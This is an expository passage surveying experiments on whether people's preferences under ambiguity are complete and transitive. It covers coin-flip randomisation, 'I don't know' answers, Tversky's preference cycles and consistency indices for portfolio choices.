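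3. Someone who likes to hedge regards a mixture of two options as at least as good as 70% if each of them is. So a 60% chance would have to be at least as good as a 70% chance.

A subject with incomplete preferences avoids the contradiction at the first step. She lets the coin decide because she can't rank the options, without judging the coin toss to be at least as good as the lottery.

Subjects' answers fitted subjective expected utility in 53% of rounds. Subjects gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 90% of these rounds, the answers contradicted the common theories that combine several priors with complete preferences, and in 43% they contradicted even a very general theory of complete preferences with a liking for hedging. These are probably underestimates, since a subject who treats all the possible lotteries as a single decision has no reason to give a range, whatever her preferences.

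Subjects chose to randomise between the two bets in 63% of rounds, and Halevy and colleagues use the third question to sort these cases by reason. Indifference explains 32% of them, because the subject valued both bets at exactly 0.5. A liking for hedging could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% fit neither explanation, and they attribute these to incomplete preferences.

Comparing two of the pairs distinguishes gaps from indifference particularly well. One pair was two squares, and the other was two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. People can compare squares by one side alone, but rectangles differ in both length and width.

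| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Valued both bets at exactly 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Median response time | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

Subjects were about equally good at comparing the squares and comparing the rectangles. But they tended to regard the bets as equal with the squares, whereas with the rectangles they tended not to know what the bets were worth. Recording only the bets would not have revealed this difference.

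Even this experiment doesn't rule out that the ranges reflect ties under the justifiability rule. An agent who follows that rule has complete preferences, and if she settles ties by tossing a coin, she too gives the range from 0.3 to 0.7 for both bets. The proof doesn't apply to her because its third step assumes a liking for mixtures that she needn't have. She regards each bet as at least as good as a 60% lottery, but she doesn't regard a coin toss between the bets as that good, because it is worth only a 50% lottery. Halevy and colleagues found that a version of the unanimity rule fitted the ranges well on average, but the justifiability rule would fit the same ranges.

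### Answering "I don't know"

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they have a preference. For *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online and had them compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. In each comparison, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or say they didn't know.

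To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's answers to estimate their preferences, then paid some subjects according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a new decision. They left out of the estimate any comparison that a subject answered with "I don't know." Everyone received $5, and one in ten also received a bonus, which averaged about $12.

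In this experiment, 39% of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They distinguished this answer from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In a separate treatment with 200 people, some of the payoffs were hidden or given by needlessly complicated formulas, and up to half of the subjects then said they didn't know. Subjects also tended to be indifferent between gambles with similar payoffs and unsure about gambles whose payoffs differed more, as one would expect if people are indifferent when two options are nearly equal in value and unsure when the trade-offs are difficult.

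The answers are less useful for distinguishing incomplete preferences from hedging. Halevy and colleagues object that subjects could not convey a preference for randomising to the estimation procedure, so those who wanted to randomise may have answered "I don't know". They also point out that the procedure doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is in a subject's interest.

More surprisingly, ambiguity mattered little. Nearly half of the subjects were unsure of the probability of a verb, and 43% of them reported at least one gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. People with wider ranges of probabilities didn't report more gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. They conclude that most gaps come from tastes, such as not knowing how much risk one wants to take.

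This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl, who found that repeated randomising almost disappeared without ambiguity. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the conflict. With two urns and one prize, only beliefs can make the comparison difficult, whereas the word gambles required subjects to trade off payoffs even when they knew the odds. The ambiguity in the word gambles was also mild, since subjects saw a list of 30 earlier words, ten of which were verbs. A single "I don't know" in 50 comparisons is also a much easier criterion to meet than repeated randomising in 21. Together, the two experiments suggest that ambiguity can create gaps but needn't be the main source of them in everyday choices.

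Nielsen and Rigotti also asked their subjects the same questions without the last two answers. In 14% of the cases where a subject had reported a strict preference, she now chose the other gamble. If each reversal reveals a hidden gap, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. That figure may be too high, because a typical subject reported about 45 strict preferences. Even if she had complete preferences and made a mistake only 5% of the time, she would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. The reversals were most common in the comparisons where other subjects said they didn't know, with a correlation of about 0.8, which is better evidence for hidden gaps.

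Cailloux and Destercke treat such instability as evidence against completeness in general. On their definition, someone prefers an option only if she is drawn to it however one puts the question. In one study they describe, 48% of subjects chose a full clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year over a partial one for $250,000. When other subjects instead named the cost at which the two programmes would be equally good, only 12% gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. Their definition makes it easy to show that preferences are incomplete, but for reasons that have nothing to do with ambiguity.

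### Cycles in repeated choices

The best-known experiment on transitivity is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a circle, so that neighbouring gambles seemed to offer almost the same chance of winning. After a first session with 18 students, he selected eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices and presented each pair of gambles to them 20 times.

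Most of the eight students usually chose the larger prize when the odds of two gambles were close, and the better odds when they were far apart. Their most frequent choices therefore formed a cycle. But Tversky had picked these students because he expected cycles from them, so his results don't show how common cycles are. The odds were also known, so the gambles involved no ambiguity.

Tversky needed the repetitions because people don't always choose the same way twice. He attributed this to "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process", in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, and Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that a large body of later experiments found the same variability in choices under risk. It makes transitivity much harder to test. Suppose someone ranks three options x, y and z in one of three ways, each a third of the time:

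- x above y above z
- y above z above x
- z above x above y

She then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. Her most frequent choices form a cycle even though her ranking is transitive at every moment.

In 2011 the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used this observation to reanalyse Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle. So if a person's ranking is transitive every time she chooses, even if it changes between choices, the frequencies with which she makes the three choices in the cycle can add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. Many data sets that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of intransitivity were compatible with transitive rankings that vary over time.

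The same limit would help to test the justifiability rule. Suppose that a person always takes 60 over 40. If she acts on a single prior each time, but not always the same one, she takes 40 over the bet on E only when her prior for E is at most 0.4, and the bet over 60 only when it is at least 0.6. The frequencies of these two choices add up to at most 100%. The justifiability rule has no such limit, since it allows her to take either option whenever they tie. If she took 40 over the bet 80% of the time and also took the bet over 60 80% of the time, changes in her prior couldn't explain her choices.

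### Transitivity with ambiguous gambles

Nielsen and Rigotti's data allow a direct test of transitivity with ambiguous acts, because each subject compared two fixed gambles with each other and with the rest. When subjects had to choose, 4.0% of their choices violated transitivity. When they could also report indifference or a gap in their preferences, violations among their strict preferences fell to 1.7%. The figure is 3.3% if one also counts violations that involve indifference, still lower than under forced choice.

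Some of this drop is automatic, since a comparison that a subject leaves open can't contribute to a violation. But 29% of the violations under forced choice involved a pair that the same subject had called a tie or a gap when free to do so, compared with 22% of the transitive choices. This gives some support to Mandler's view that people's judgements are transitive but incomplete, and that intransitivity appears when they have to choose anyway. His view can't explain all the violations, because most involved no pair that the subject had found hard to rank. Simple mistakes probably account for many of them.

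### How consistent are portfolio choices?

The most demanding test of the axioms under ambiguity uses portfolios of three securities, two of which pay off in states of unknown probability. Dembo and colleagues analyse the choices of 154 subjects, using data that other economists collected for a 2014 paper. Each subject divided a budget among the securities 50 times at varying prices and was paid for one randomly drawn round. For comparison, another 168 subjects did the same with all three probabilities known.

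If a subject buys portfolio x when she could have afforded portfolio y, she reveals that she finds x at least as good as y. If y cost less than x, she could have bought y and had money left over for more, so one normally infers that she strictly prefers x. A subject is perfectly consistent if these inferences never form a cycle. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this happens exactly when some continuous utility function that increases with every payoff could have produced all her choices.

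Over 50 choices, almost everyone is inconsistent at least once, so it is more useful to measure how serious the inconsistencies are. The critical cost-efficiency index measures this by how much we must shrink the subject's budgets to remove the contradictions. Suppose she buys portfolio x when portfolio y would have cost 90% of her budget, and later buys y when x would have cost 95%. These purchases contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears if we count only portfolios that cost less than 95% of her budget as available, because x then no longer counts as available when she buys y. Her index is 0.95, which can be read as wasting up to 5% of her money through inconsistency. An index of 1 means perfect consistency.

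| | Unknown probabilities | Known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of contradictory pairs | 4 | 4 |
| Median number of cycles of any length | 10 | 7 |
| Median share of budget wasted | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Share wasted by the subject at the 90th percentile | 13.6% | 17.2% |

Only 20 of the 154 subjects were perfectly consistent, but most came close, and the consistency indices of subjects who faced ambiguity did not differ significantly from those of subjects who knew the odds. This counts against the idea that ambiguity makes choice less orderly. If people facing ambiguity often lacked a ranking and picked whatever came to mind, they should have contradicted themselves more than people who knew the odds.

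The agent with several priors for E shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a ticket on E costs 55 and the opposite ticket costs 45. With 55 to spend, she buys the ticket on E, relying on the prior of 0.7. Later the prices are reversed, and she buys the opposite ticket, relying on the prior of 0.3. Both the unanimity rule and the justifiability rule allow these choices, which give her an index of only 45/55, or about 0.82. Few subjects in the experiment had an index that low.

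Ambiguity did affect what people bought. One subject almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities, so his payoff hardly depended on which of the two states occurred. His index is 0.94 if any increasing utility function is allowed, but only 0.66 if he must maximise expected utility with equal probabilities. On the test for expected utility, 29% of subjects score above 0.9, compared with 68% on a test that also allows for sensitivity to ambiguity. A more flexible theory always fits better, but Dembo and colleagues found that the improvement was larger for real subjects than for simulated ones who made unsystematic errors. As in Ellsberg's urn, ambiguity systematically affects the form of people's rankings, not whether they have one.

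### What forced choices can't detect

A high index doesn't show that a subject could rank every pair of portfolios. She may have had no idea whether one was better than another and followed a simple rule, such as buying equal amounts of the ambiguous securities or assuming equal probabilities. If she uses the same rule each time, her choices are perfectly consistent. Gilboa and colleagues' agent, who has incomplete judgements but chooses by the maxmin rule, would score 1. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people facing ambiguity can act on a complete and transitive ranking, but it provides little evidence about whether their considered judgements form such a ranking.

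A low index is also hard to interpret. With three securities, a subject's choices can form a longer cycle even when no two of them contradict each other. Dembo and colleagues read contradictory pairs as failures of completeness and these longer cycles as failures of transitivity. Every inconsistent subject had at least one contradictory pair, and only 25 also had a longer cycle with no contradictory pair in it. On this reading, incompleteness is much more common than intransitivity.

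But that reading holds only if a person who passes over a cheaper portfolio strictly prefers the one she buys. Someone who follows the justifiability rule may have been indifferent between the two, even though the cheaper one would have left her with money to spare. She can produce a contradictory pair even though her preferences are complete, as the agent with the two tickets did. A simple mistake can also produce one. Contradictory pairs were just as common when the probabilities were known, so ambiguity is unlikely to have caused most of them.

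It is also hard to test directly whether someone's choices maximise an incomplete preference. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, the test becomes computationally hard if the researcher can't choose the menus. The experiments that offer a coin flip or an "I don't know" option avoid this difficulty by relying on assumptions about what people with incomplete preferences will do.

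### From behaviour to rationality

Counting violations cannot settle whether the axioms are requirements of rationality. People make mistakes in arithmetic, but that doesn't make its rules optional. Even if all 218 students in Toronto had reported gaps, a defender of completeness could still say that they were all being irrational.

The reply would be quite plausible in that case. The shapes had definite areas, and a student with a ruler could have worked out which was larger. Her range of probabilities reflects the limits of her eyesight and patience, which may excuse it but don't justify it. A range is easier to justify for Cettolin and Riedl's urn, because no amount of thought could reveal its contents.

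Experiments are more relevant to rationality when they test whether people stand by their choices once they understand them. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found that many subjects in an ambiguity experiment didn't fully understand the problem. After further explanation, their choices moved towards the predictions of theories of ambiguity aversion, whether or not those predictions also fitted expected utility. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as a sign that the subjects found such behaviour reasonable. However, the result concerns ambiguity aversion, so it bears mainly on independence.

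A similar experiment on the two axioms would recruit people who let a coin decide between the unknown urn and a 40% chance, and also between the urn and a 60% chance. It would then explain that they can't be indifferent in both cases without violating transitivity. Some would presumably settle on a single value for the urn. Others might say that they never meant to call the options equally good, or that they did and see nothing wrong with it. Their answers would show which axiom people are willing to give up after reflection, which can't be learned from their choices alone, but wouldn't prove anyone right.
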